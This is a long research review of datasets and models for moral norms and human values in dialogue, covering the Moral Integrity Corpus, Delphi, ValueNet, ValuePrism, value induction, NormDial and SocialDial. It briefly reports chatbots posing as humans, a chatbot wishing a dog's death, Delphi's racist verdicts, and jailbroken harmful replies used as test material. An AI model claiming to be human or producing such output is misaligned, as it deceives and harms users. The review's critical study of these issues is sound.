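| You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works. | Fits it | Care, liberty |

As in Social Chemistry 101, no rule takes priority, so the corpus contains no overall verdict on the reply. Two people can disagree even when they appeal to the same moral foundation. Concern for health, for example, supports both the rule against harmful substances and the rule in favour of effective treatment.

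All four rules treat the speaker as a person who smokes marijuana. None of them mentions that a chatbot doesn't smoke or have anxiety, which makes the reply false whatever one thinks of marijuana. Chatbots of that period often claimed to live human lives, and the workers mostly judged the behavior described rather than the false claim to be human. A developer who wanted to stop a system from posing as a person would need different labels.

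The questions about acceptance and severity measure different things. The workers expected over 99% of people to accept both the rule against killing a partner and the rule against making up facts, but they gave the first a severity of 5 and the second a severity of 1. In another exchange, the user's mother has terminal cancer and wishes she could move somewhere that allows assisted suicide. The worker's rule is that people should have the right to end their own lives. The worker gave it a severity of 3 but expected only 5% to 25% of people to accept it.

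### Agreement between workers, and their politics

To take part, workers had to be in the United States and answer at least six of seven test questions correctly. Most questions asked for the foundation behind a rule, and some of the answers are debatable, such as loyalty for "Lying is wrong". The foundation labels therefore partly reflect how well workers learned the researchers' scheme. A researcher also checked every submission in a trial round, and admitted workers to the main task once they had completed at least four in a row correctly.

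To measure reliability, Ziems and colleagues had new workers label each rule again, out of context, with three labels per rule. They report intraclass correlations from 0.42 to 0.72 for the four attributes. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in the labels that comes from differences between the rules rather than between the people labelling them, so 1 would mean the people made no difference. Krippendorff's alpha was lower for severity and worldwide acceptance, which they attribute to people using five-point scales differently.

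Their comparison of people with classifiers gives a clearer idea of the noise. Human ratings correlated at only 0.30 with the reference labels for severity, and 0.17 for worldwide acceptance. ALBERT, a small language model trained on the corpus, reached 0.59 and 0.44. On the moral foundations, people's F1 scores ranged from 31 for sanctity to 57 for care, and ALBERT did better on all six. A model trained on thousands of labels can learn the usual rating for a type of rule, while each person rates on their own scale, so ALBERT's higher scores don't make it a better judge of morality. People did better only at judging whether a reply agreed with a rule, the most factual of the four questions, with an F1 score of 83 against 76.

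The low figure for worldwide acceptance is not surprising, since the question asked Americans to guess what the rest of the world thinks.

Ziems and colleagues also recorded the workers' politics, which the other well-known moral datasets of the time did not. Of the 186 workers, 25% leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. If those annotations were spread at random, nearly half of the exchanges (0.78³, or 47%) would have no rule from a conservative. The workers filled in a short questionnaire on moral foundations, and their answers followed the pattern that Graham, Haidt and Nosek had found among liberals and conservatives.

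Recording this lets researchers measure the effect of the imbalance, though it doesn't correct it. For example, they can check whether liberals and conservatives assign different severities to rules about authority. But the political labels are American, so they aren't much help in predicting how people in Lagos or Jakarta would see the rules.

### Models that write the rules

Ziems and colleagues trained three language models, GPT-2, T5 and BART, to write rules for exchanges outside their training data. Human judges rated the relevance of 200 rules from each model from 1 to 5. At their best settings, GPT-2 scored 4.03 and T5 4.02, while rules written by workers scored 4.03. Copying a rule from the most similar exchange in the training data scored 3.65, and picking a rule at random scored 2.37. BART wrote the most fluent rules of all, but they were about as relevant as rules picked at random.

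Ziems and colleagues also report that T5 wrote irrelevant rules, defined as those with a relevance score below 2, nearly 28% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with its average of 4.02 out of 5, because the remaining rules would need to average more than 4.8. If both figures are right, T5 usually wrote highly relevant rules but failed badly the rest of the time, which is a problem for a tool meant to explain a chatbot's behaviour.

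A model trained on the one-sentence situations of Social Chemistry 101 did worse on these exchanges, with a relevance of 3.68, and only 64% of its rules were well formed. Ziems and colleagues suggest four ways in which conversation is harder:

- A speaker may hold a mixed view, such as supporting the troops but not the war.
- Chatbots break moral rules out of nowhere. One answered a question about the equal value of life by saying it would enjoy seeing the user's dog die in a fight.
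- The question can change what a reply means. "I discovered how much I love my sister" was an answer to a question about the speaker's latest romantic interest.
- Some questions leave no good answer, such as which family member the speaker would choose to kill.

They illustrate these difficulties but don't score the models on each one separately, so it isn't clear which of them caused the irrelevant rules.

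### Delphi and the authority of the crowd

While Ziems and colleagues were working on the corpus, a public argument broke out over whether anyone should train models on crowdworkers' moral judgments. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, the program that returned a moral verdict on any situation. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes what followed. Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking a question.

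Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that a program which outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgment, whatever its builders intended. They argued that describing what people think would mean surveying different populations and reporting the results. They also saw no sign that Delphi's workers had filled in a questionnaire on their moral attitudes.

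Talat and colleagues' revised paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), develops the objection to averaging moral judgments. At a country fair, the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. This was possible because there was a true weight to estimate. They argue that moral questions have no such measurable answer, so the average opinion is only the prevailing one. Prejudice against Roma people is the majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments collected there could learn to treat that prejudice as moral.

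Greater accuracy would not help either. Moral views change because people argue about them, as they did over slavery, but nobody can argue with a program that gives no reasons. Nobody is responsible for its verdicts either, since the workers never made them and the program can't be held to account. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". They would rather developers build in specific protections that don't require a program to understand ethics, much as carmakers install seat belts to save lives.

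Delphi's builders answered at length in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the principles behind people's moral judgments by collecting many judgments and looking for patterns. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should correct those patterns, because a whole population can share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept this and say Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on how to behave.

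Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels in 92.8% of new cases from its own dataset, against 79.5% for GPT-4. Those labels came mainly from educated white Americans, so the result shows that Delphi imitated this group better than GPT-4 did, not that its moral judgments were better. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on 8,094 statements pairing rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with different groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases overall, but in 6% of those about social class or wealth. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so Delphi seems to have treated the original statements as claims about what people actually get rather than what they are entitled to.

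Adding training examples on social justice, labeled by crowdworkers, reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. This repair is sensible, but it supports Talat and colleagues on the main point. To call Delphi's answers errors, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that everyone has these rights, which they could not have learned from any survey of opinion.

Ziems and colleagues knew of the 2021 criticism and tried to design their dataset to avoid it. They average nothing and keep the three rules for each exchange separate, even when the rules conflict. The labels for severity and worldwide acceptance mark each rule as a matter of opinion. They leave it to experts to decide later what a chatbot may say, and they require users of the data to sign an agreement. They say the rules describe moral assumptions that language models already contain.

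This defence works better for "It's okay to try recreational drugs", which is a plausible assumption behind the marijuana reply, than for "Breaking the law is wrong", which the reply goes against. When a reply breaks a rule, the rule is the worker's standard for judging the chatbot, and the corpus describes what the worker believes.

### Revised answers as training data

The revised answers are even harder to call descriptive, because Ziems and colleagues collected them so that future moderation systems could recommend better replies as well as censor bad ones. In one exchange, the chatbot says it is acceptable to discipline a stranger's child. The worker objected, but guessed that only about half of the world's people would agree with the objection. The revised answer still states without qualification that disciplining strangers' children isn't okay, so a model trained on it would learn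 only one side of the disagreement.

In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion on 23,600 examples from the corpus. They trained the models to identify morally wrong replies and rewrite them. To produce the training explanations, they gave the language model DeepSeek the verdict, the moral foundations and the revised answer, and asked it to explain step by step why the verdict was right, rather than decide whether it was.

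In the corpus, "disagree" means that a reply conflicts with the rule one worker happened to write. Chen and colleagues treat such a reply as morally incorrect and the revised answer as morally correct. Their instructions to DeepSeek omit the rule, its severity and its expected acceptance. The marijuana reply would count as incorrect if the example came from the worker who thought of the law, and correct if it came from the one who thought of medical treatment. This may be one reason their 3-billion-parameter model scored only 0.656 at predicting the workers' verdicts, and 0.676 when they supplied the right foundations.

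The training did make models better at removing harmful content. Chen and colleagues tested them on 420 exchanges, half of them harmless and half with replies of the kind that users obtain by tricking a model past its safety training. GPT judged whether the rewritten replies were still harmful:

| Model | Asked to make the reply less harmful | Trained without explanations | Trained with explanations from the corpus |
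|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.574 | 0.605 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.505 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.602 | 0.889 | 0.912 |

Only the smallest model gained much from the explanations. In addition, the test covers topics such as human trafficking, where the workers' politics hardly matter. It can't show what the models learned about drugs, religion or assisted dying, where the revised answers favor one side.

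It is also unclear how far such training carries over to new cases. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 on the Moral Integrity Corpus and on Social Chemistry 101. Mistral's rules came much closer to the workers' wording when it named the moral foundation first, and its overlap score on the Moral Integrity Corpus rose from 0.168 to 0.379. But when they trained BERT, a smaller model, to identify the foundations, it learned its training examples almost perfectly and did much worse on new ones, and more data barely helped. Liu and colleagues argue that models learn which texts are similar, whereas situations that involve the same foundation may have nothing else in common. For example, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother both count as breaches of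 authority.

Liu and colleagues rule out task difficulty as the main cause, because BERT mastered the training examples. But a model can also memorise inconsistent labels, and people did poorly on the foundations too, so some of the gap probably comes from the labels. They also kept only examples with a single foundation, which removes cases like the rule about medical treatment, where care and liberty both apply.

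The descriptive defence therefore holds for a researcher who compares the three rules, but not for a chatbot trained on the revised answers. The chatbot's users see one opinion, without the rule behind it or the worker's guess at how many people would disagree. A developer could reduce this problem by training only on answers whose rules workers expect almost everyone to accept, and by publishing that choice so that others could dispute it. But the filter would depend on the workers' guesses about worldwide opinion, which are the least reliable labels in the corpus.

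## Human values rated on everyday situations

A value-driven dialogue system infers the user's values or uses a stated set of values to guide its replies. Qiu and colleagues published ValueNet in 2021 to help build such systems. In their example, a robot invites Jerry for beers, and Jerry replies that it's tempting but bad for their fitness. The robot should infer that Jerry prefers a disciplined life and suggest something healthier next time. To do so, it must interpret the reply in light of the invitation. ValueNet's 21,374 items, however, are single sentences from Social Chemistry 101 rather than exchanges, and average about twelve words.

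### Keywords, votes and scores

Qiu and colleagues searched Social Chemistry 101 for words connected with each of Schwartz's ten values. They started with words from Schwartz's definitions, such as "wealth" for power and "helpful" for benevolence. They then added associated words from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and nearby words from GloVe, a program that places words used in similar contexts close together. People then checked the lists.

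Each item pairs a sentence with one value. Crowdworkers read the definition of the value and decided whether the situation promotes it ("yes"), hinders it ("no") or has nothing to do with it ("unrelated"). Qiu and colleagues scored these answers as +1, −1 and 0. A score of +1 for benevolence means that the action should appeal to someone who cares about benevolence, not that the person in the sentence cares about it.

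The keyword search could return the sentence "Never cleaning the kitchen in a shared flat" as a security item, because Schwartz's definition of security includes the word "clean". Four workers then read that security means the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and oneself. If three of them think of harmony in the flat and answer "no", while the fourth answers "unrelated", the item scores −1 for security. Most people would probably object to the dirty kitchen because it is inconsiderate, which is closer to conformity. Workers would rate the sentence for conformity only if it also contained a conformity keyword.

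Workers had to answer a practice question correctly to take part, and each set of ten questions included two hidden test questions. The test questions came from 100 items that two PhD students had labelled the same way. Of 681 workers, 443 qualified. Like the entry test for the Moral Integrity Corpus, this screening favours people who interpret the categories as the researchers do.

### The effect of discarding disagreement

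The workers agreed on 64.9% of ratings, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.48. Qiu and colleagues then kept only the items on which at least three of the four workers gave the same answer. They calculated kappa before this step, so agreement is higher on the remaining items than on the full set.

Some split votes come from mistakes and others from different ideas of what benevolence requires, for instance when the truth would hurt a friend. Cases of the second kind are the most likely to fall below three votes, and they are also where it matters most whose values a chatbot is following. Qiu and colleagues say they wanted commonly agreed attitudes. A model trained on the resulting data learns what each value means to most of these workers, but not where they disagree.

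A second version of the dataset, called "augmented", keeps items with less agreement but labels them "unrelated" (0). If two workers say that an action promotes a value and two say that it hinders it, the item gets the same label as a sentence that no one connected with the value. With this version, the F1 score of BERT, the model used most in the paper, rose from 0.50 to 0.55 for unrelated items but fell from 0.51 to 0.41 for items that promote a value.

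More recent work treats disagreement between labellers as information. *Whose Values?* (2025) studies how people differ in the values they see in the same social media posts. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) trains models to predict which arguments labellers will disagree on, either by predicting each person's labels and comparing them or by classifying the argument directly. It counts an argument as subjective if even one labeller chooses a different set of values. By that standard, every ValueNet item with a vote of three to one is subjective.

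### A profile of ten numbers

The model that Qiu and colleagues trained on ValueNet takes a sentence and the name of a value and produces a number between −1 and 1. Running it once for each value gives a profile of ten numbers. Training penalised the square of each error, so predicting 0 minimises the expected penalty when a sentence is equally likely to promote or hinder a value. A 0 can therefore mean that the value is irrelevant or that the model failed to distinguish promoting it from hindering it.

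The profile is high on power and conformity for "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" and on benevolence for "I miss mom". Qiu and colleagues take these profiles to show what the speaker values, which goes further than the question the workers answered. A parent might insist on separate beds out of benevolence, because the child sleeps better that way. The profile for "I forgot how to be happy" is almost flat, and they concede that the model needs to distinguish values better.

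BERT gave the right answer for 61% of test items overall. Qiu and colleagues also report its accuracy for each value in the original version of the dataset:

| Value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.82 |
| Benevolence | 0.68 |
| Hedonism | 0.63 |
| Tradition | 0.60 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 |
| Achievement | 0.56 |
| Security | 0.52 |
| Universalism | 0.51 |
| Self-direction | 0.45 |
| Power | 0.35 |

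Choosing one of the three answers at random would score 0.33, so the model had learned almost nothing usable about power. The overall score is also weaker than it looks, because the detailed results imply that about half the test items are labeled "hinders", and a program that always gave that answer would score about 0.5.

Another model, BART, has the highest reported accuracy, 0.67, but according to the same results it identified none of the "hinders" items. With none of them identified, its accuracy could be no more than about 0.5, so one of the two figures must be wrong. All these models date from 2019 or earlier, and the results are mainly of historical interest, but everything Qiu and colleagues then did with dialogue relied on scores of this quality.

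### Value scores as rewards

To bring the scores into conversation, Qiu and colleagues used PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of small talk in which each speaker plays a character described in at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". They first trained two language models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, to imitate the conversations. They then alternated this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward depends on how well the values in the replies match those in the character's description:

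1. The value model produces a ten-number profile for every sentence of the description and every reply.
2. For each reply, a program compares its profile with that of each descriptive sentence by multiplying the two scores for each value and adding up the products. It keeps the highest total, r, which is at most 1.
3. If r is positive, the program raises it to the power γ, which is 1 plus the number of replies matched to the same sentence.
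4. It adds up the results and divides by the number of sentences in the description.

The third step discourages a chatbot from mentioning skiing in every reply. If two replies each have an r of 0.8 and match different sentences, each contributes 0.8², or 0.64, for a total of 1.28 before the division. If both match "I like to ski", each contributes 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the total falls to about 1.02.

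When a reply conflicts with the whole description and r is negative, the formula as printed makes the exponent negative too. It then deducts 100 points for a slight conflict, with r at −0.1, but only about 1.2 for a severe one, with r at −0.9. Qiu and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this.

They tested the models with the original descriptions and with revised ones, which reword the originals or make them more general or more specific. Each cell gives the result without the reward and then with it:

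| Model and description | Real reply ranked first | Perplexity | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 14.51% → 16.44% | 17.23 → 16.83 | 18.74% → 18.76% |
| GPT-2, revised | 10.31% → 12.19% | 20.64 → 19.98 | 18.29% → 17.88% |
| DialoGPT, original | 20.20% → 20.97% | 14.38 → 13.84 | 20.16% → 20.22% |
| DialoGPT, revised | 15.80% → 18.83% | 17.35 → 17.01 | 19.08% → 19.79% |

The first measure is how often the model picks the reply a person actually wrote from a list of candidates. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model gives that reply a higher probability. Word overlap barely changed with the original descriptions and fell for GPT-2 with the revised ones, although Qiu and colleagues claim a significant improvement on every measure. They also claim the best perplexity and word overlap of any system at the time, but with the original descriptions, DialoGPT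 already beat the previous best system on both measures before they added the reward. Its perplexity was 14.38, compared with 15.12 for the previous best system.

All three measures compare a model's behaviour with what one person wrote while playing a character, and none of them measures values. A chatbot can do well by sticking to the character's hobbies and family. For example, it doesn't need information about Schwartz's values to match "I plan to ski this weekend" with "I like to ski". The results therefore show closer persona matching. To show that values contributed, Qiu and colleagues would have needed to compare their method with a reward for similar subject matter, or with a version that used shuffled value scores.

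One result suggests that the reward may have done more than encourage copying. Copying is less useful when descriptions are reworded, yet DialoGPT's gain in picking the real reply was larger with the revised descriptions (3.03 percentage points) than with the originals (0.77). GPT-2 shows no such difference. A more direct test would give a chatbot two characters with the same hobbies and family but opposite priorities, one cautious and one adventurous, and check whether their replies to a climbing invitation differ.

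### Value scores and emotions

Qiu and colleagues also used the profiles to recognise emotions in EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations with 32 emotion labels. BERT classified the emotions with 42.93% accuracy from the text alone and 45.67% when also given the ten value scores. They then added the predicted emotion to the start of a chatbot's input, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!"

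Adding an emotion label predicted without value scores lowered DialoGPT's perplexity from 13.48 to 12.32, and using the value scores lowered it only slightly further, to 12.12. For the older model GPT, the emotion label lowered perplexity from 14.74 to 14.46, and using the value scores produced a larger drop, to 14.01.

The improvement in emotion recognition is small but consistent, since a lighter version of BERT gained about as much. It is less clear that values explain the improvement. The value model was trained on thousands of extra sentences about good and bad behaviour, so its scores may simply indicate whether something pleasant or unpleasant has happened. A comparison with an ordinary sentiment score, which rates text as positive or negative, would have helped to test this. Recognising that someone is proud is also a different task from working out what they value.

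### Later value-labelled texts

Later datasets rate each text on many values at once. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) presents 9,324 arguments, each with a conclusion, a reason and a label for whether the reason supports or opposes the conclusion. Three workers judged every argument on 54 values, grouped into 20 categories adapted from Schwartz's theory. For each value, they decided whether someone could use it to justify the argument, even if the workers themselves disagreed. This question is clearer than ValueNet's because it separates the worker's opinion from the meaning of the text.

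One argument against ending economic sanctions is that they "provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly". It is labeled with societal security and with concern for universal justice and equality. Most of the arguments (94%) have at least two values, so asking about only one value per sentence, as ValueNet does, would miss most of the values behind an argument.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues still merged the three workers' answers into one label with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each worker is. They also looked for material from outside the United States, including Indian debate topics, a Chinese question-and-answer site and Islamic religious texts, but all the labellers had a Western background. Nearly four fifths of the arguments come from a single collection written by crowdworkers. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a later competition, used about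 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words in eight languages, but these are not conversations either.

The values in ValuePrism come from GPT-4 rather than a fixed list. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Kaleidoscope* that majority votes hide real conflicts between values. To build ValuePrism, they took 31,000 situations from questions the public had typed into Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts, and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that might matter in each. GPT-4 also marked whether each consideration supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. For "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The dataset has 218,000 such entries but does not record which consideration should prevail.

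When Sorensen and colleagues checked a tenth of the data, all three human judges approved 91% of the entries. The judges suggested a missing consideration 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because people paid by the task have little reason to fill in an optional box. The lists record GPT-4's predictions of what people care about. A survey of 613 people found no significant differences between social groups in whether they accepted the entries, but a person's agreement that honesty is relevant is little evidence of how much weight they give it.

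Kaleido, a smaller model trained on ValuePrism, produces such lists for new situations. In one published example, "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", it marks law-abiding behaviour as counting against the action, although driving at the speed limit is legal.

Researchers now also rate real conversations. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) gives a language model the whole preceding thread when it rates a comment, and separates comments that oppose a value from those that don't mention it. This distinction matters because a model can otherwise give low ratings to values that never came up, as happened in pilot tests for *Value Faces* (2026). That paper has a model rate a person's messages from 1 to 5 on each of Schwartz's values, with a separate code for "no data". ValueNet relies on keywords, but *Personalized Alignment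 of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) doesn't count merely naming a value, such as "tradition", as evidence of it, and raises the score only for what the text recommends and why.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, tracked values from turn to turn in debates on 60 topics, comparing human debaters with several language models. They used entropy to measure how widely a speech spreads its appeals across ten values. Entropy is 0 when a speech appeals to only one value and about 2.3 when it appeals equally to all ten. The models' debates covered at least as many values as the human debates, but the models' individual speeches spread their appeals more widely. Labeling each sentence separately could not show this difference, because it depends on how the sentences in a speech fit together.

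### Values that models confuse

Any reward or profile of this kind depends on recognising the right value. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Models ranked the three values that best fit each text. Across 20 models, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the top three included the correct value 89.2% of the time. In half the errors, the model chose a neighbour of the correct value on Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected from how often each model used each label.

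Several confusions went mostly in one direction:

| Correct value | Model's first choice | Share of texts | Share in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

In the first case, models mistake a demand for equal treatment of everyone for kindness to particular people. In the second, they detect that a rule keeps people safe but miss the wish to follow it. Stimulation and hedonism are the exception, because models mistake each for the other almost equally often.

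Such errors don't cancel out when a system adds up labels to describe a person or group. In the pooled results, models overstated openness to change by 4.91 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.00 points. A chatbot that adapted to such a profile would treat its users as somewhat more interested in novelty than they are, and somewhat less attached to custom and safety.

Chetvergov and colleagues took their reference labels from two language models, using only the texts on which the models agreed, about a third of those both had labelled. Two people then labelled each text independently, and they chose the same value only 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.582). Individual people matched the reference in 78.1% of cases, while the best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched it in 85.9%. Because models chose the reference labels, Gemma's lead over people may only show that it labels texts as other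 models do. The main confusions also appeared in the 611 texts on which both people agreed with the reference, so those findings are more secure than the ranking. The models discussed by name are much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose error rates may differ.

### Side effects of training towards one value

Qiu and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for matching a character's values but didn't check what else changed. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) checked for such side effects when inducing 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. They chose traits that can appear in a reply instead of using Schwartz's list, because that list presumes a being with preferences about its life.

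Arora and colleagues started from four existing collections of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a language model to list the values in every answer. To train for honesty, they kept the pairs in which only one answer showed honesty and made that answer the preferred one, even if the original labellers had rejected it. They trained eight versions of three open models this way, and also tried simply instructing the models to express the value.

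For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the instruction increased expression of the target value far more than the training did. OLMo 2's instruction-tuned version expressed the value in 2.7% of its replies at first, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the instruction alone and 56.4% with both. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did not follow the instruction until after the training.

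Steering a model towards one value also made it express others. Models steered towards justice also expressed fairness, for example, and those steered towards creativity expressed innovation. Steering towards any of the 15 values made models use more empathetic language and validate users more. Steering towards humour made them speak more often as if they had a body. Models refused more harmful requests when steered towards honesty or empathy, but fewer when steered towards creativity, which reduced refusals more than deception or violence did. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes in behaviour.

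The training labels are uneven, with human judges confirming the intended value in 99% of the sampled answers for violence but only 38% for empathy. The low figure for empathy may be because people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic and don't notice when one does. Arora and colleagues also measured changes in tone and refusals by comparing a model that had both the training and the instruction with one that had neither. A chatbot told to be creative may comply with a harmful request because of the instruction alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the change training alone would produce.

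## Generated conversations that keep or break a norm

Recorded conversations seldom contain a clear breach of a norm, and writing such conversations by hand is slow. For one of the corpora below, people took more than an hour, on average, to write 20 examples. So from 2023, researchers had language models write conversations around norms. The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund three of the resulting corpora. In NormDial and SocialDial, both from 2023, a model starts from a norm and writes a conversation that keeps or breaks it. In NormHint, from 2026, the model writes a quarrel and then looks for broken norms.

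### One norm in five stages

*NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 4,231 two-person conversations in Chinese and English, with 29,550 turns. ChatGPT did most of the writing, in five stages. The apology norm below comes from the examples that Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT to imitate.

- **Stage 0, norms.** Li and colleagues began with ten categories from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that supplies language data to researchers: apologies, compliments, condolences, criticism, greetings, leave-taking, persuasion, requests, responses to compliments, and thanks. Each came with five Chinese norms. ChatGPT proposed more, and native speakers corrected or removed the bad ones. One norm is that people who disturb someone should apologise at once and let the other person say whether they are hurt.
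- **Stage 1, scenario.** ChatGPT lists ten pairings of people and places in which the norm could matter, such as strangers on a street.
- **Stage 2, situation.** It adds details. Dawei, on his way home, bumps into Susan, a New Yorker who is lost on her first visit to China.
- **Stage 3, dialogue.** It writes the conversation. Dawei apologises, asks Susan whether he hit her, remarks on her Chinese and wishes her a happy new year.
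- **Stage 4, labels.** It sums up the norm as an action, names the character who should perform it, and labels each turn "adhered", "violated" or "not relevant". Dawei's apology would count as adhered and his new year's greeting as not relevant.

The scenario and situation stages are there for variety. When ChatGPT wrote dialogues directly from the norms, it repeated itself much more.

The final list has 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. ChatGPT produced the American ones by writing an equivalent or a contrast for each Chinese norm. For example, when a senior person pays a compliment, a Chinese speaker can answer that they still have many shortcomings, while an American would usually just say thank you. This method makes the two lists easy to compare, but it leaves out American norms that have no Chinese counterpart.

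Some of the norms are permissions, which fit the labels badly. One allows people of higher status to use direct language and a strong tone when they criticise someone below them. In the example, a coach tells a player that his mistake lost the team the match. The coach's three critical turns are labelled "adhered", and the player's replies are labelled "not relevant" because he isn't the one criticising. But a gentle coach would not have broken the norm either, so it is unclear what a violation would look like.

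ChatGPT also had trouble breaking American norms. Annotators checked 218 stage 2 situations. All 56 Chinese situations that were meant to break a norm did so, but only 40 of the 54 American ones did. This may be partly because of how the norms were worded. A norm such as "it is common to express gratitude" describes what people usually do, and someone who does otherwise may be unusual without being rude. Annotators agreed less about broken norms (Fleiss's kappa 0.44) than about kept ones (0.59). Li and colleagues left situations that strayed from their norms out of the cleaned version of the corpus.

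### Ratings against real and hand-written dialogue

Three people rated each sampled conversation from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For comparison, Li and colleagues used 200 transcripts of Chinese television and online video from the Linguistic Data Consortium, 200 conversations from the English collection DailyDialog, and 20 dialogues in each language that native speakers wrote for the purpose.

| Source | Natural | Native-sounding | Coherent | Interesting |
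|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormDial, Chinese | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.66 |
| Video transcripts, Chinese | 3.69 | 3.81 | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Hand-written, Chinese | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| NormDial, English | 4.41 | 4.78 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| DailyDialog, English | 4.39 | 4.40 | 4.72 | 4.34 |
| Hand-written, English | 4.15 | 4.95 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

The generated Chinese conversations are clearly worse than the human-written ones on every quality. In English, ChatGPT's conversations are better than the human-written ones on everything except sounding native, though 20 dialogues are a small sample.

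Li and colleagues conclude that their corpus matches or exceeds naturally occurring dialogue, but the comparison with recorded speech supports this less than it seems to. People interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and refer to things that a transcript doesn't show, so a transcript of real talk will score badly on coherence. A coherence score of 4.85 suggests tidy writing, which is a drawback if the aim is to train a program for real conversations. A comparison with DailyDialog can't show whether the English dialogues match real speech, because DailyDialog's conversations were written for teaching the language.

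Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) also criticized ChatGPT's weakness outside English. In their paper on *NormGenesis*, a later corpus that adds repairs of broken norms, they found that the same method in Korean produced sudden shifts in politeness and characters who constantly nodded.

### Who is speaking, and where

A direct order such as "Send me the file" may be fine between brothers but rude from a junior employee to a director. NormDial describes such circumstances only in the text of the norm or the situation. *SocialDial* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) records them as separate labels, called social factors. Social distance is how close the speakers are (family, friends, romantic partners, colleagues or strangers). Social relation is mainly about power, with pairs such as student and professor or customer and server. Other labels give the place, the topic and whether the occasion is formal.

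A norm is then a rule with conditions: IF the relation is chief and subordinate AND the occasion is formal, THEN a certain way of making a request keeps or breaks the norm. A program can identify these conditions more easily than those in a rule of thumb. Separate labels also let a researcher hold the norm constant and change only the relation between the speakers.

SocialDial covers Chinese norms for greetings, requests, apologies, persuasion and criticism, divided into 14 subcategories. Ten Chinese students, who first had to pass a test, wrote 1,563 of the conversations, each based on an assigned norm, action and topic. This part of the corpus therefore reflects a few people's understanding of these norms.

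ChatGPT wrote the other 4,870 conversations from templates filled with social factors. In the published example, Zhan and colleagues first asked it for five improper ways for a son to criticise his mother in a restaurant, then for a conversation in which he does so, with a note after each of his turns on whether he had broken the norm. The program also drew a topic at random, in this case missing children, so the son tells his mother that she is always idle and doesn't care about missing children. Random combinations fill gaps in the data, but some produce conversations that hardly anyone has.

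As a result, formal occasions make up 88% of the corpus's generated conversations and 36% of its hand-written ones. The corpus also has 261 generated conversations set in refugee camps, compared with nine hand-written ones.

Student annotators checked 300 generated and hand-written conversations, and for both kinds they chose "natural and coherent" in over 70% of their ratings (kappa = 0.54). But when Zhan and colleagues used a language model to map conversations by similarity, the generated and hand-written ones mostly fell in different regions, and generated conversations on the same topic lay close together. Someone reading one conversation at a time can't tell that hundreds of others resemble it.

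The difference matters for training. Zhan and colleagues trained two small Chinese language models to detect broken norms and tested them on hand-written conversations. The scores are F1, out of 100:

| Training data | ZH-BERT | ZH-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written only | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Generated only | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Both | 42.9 | 44.1 |

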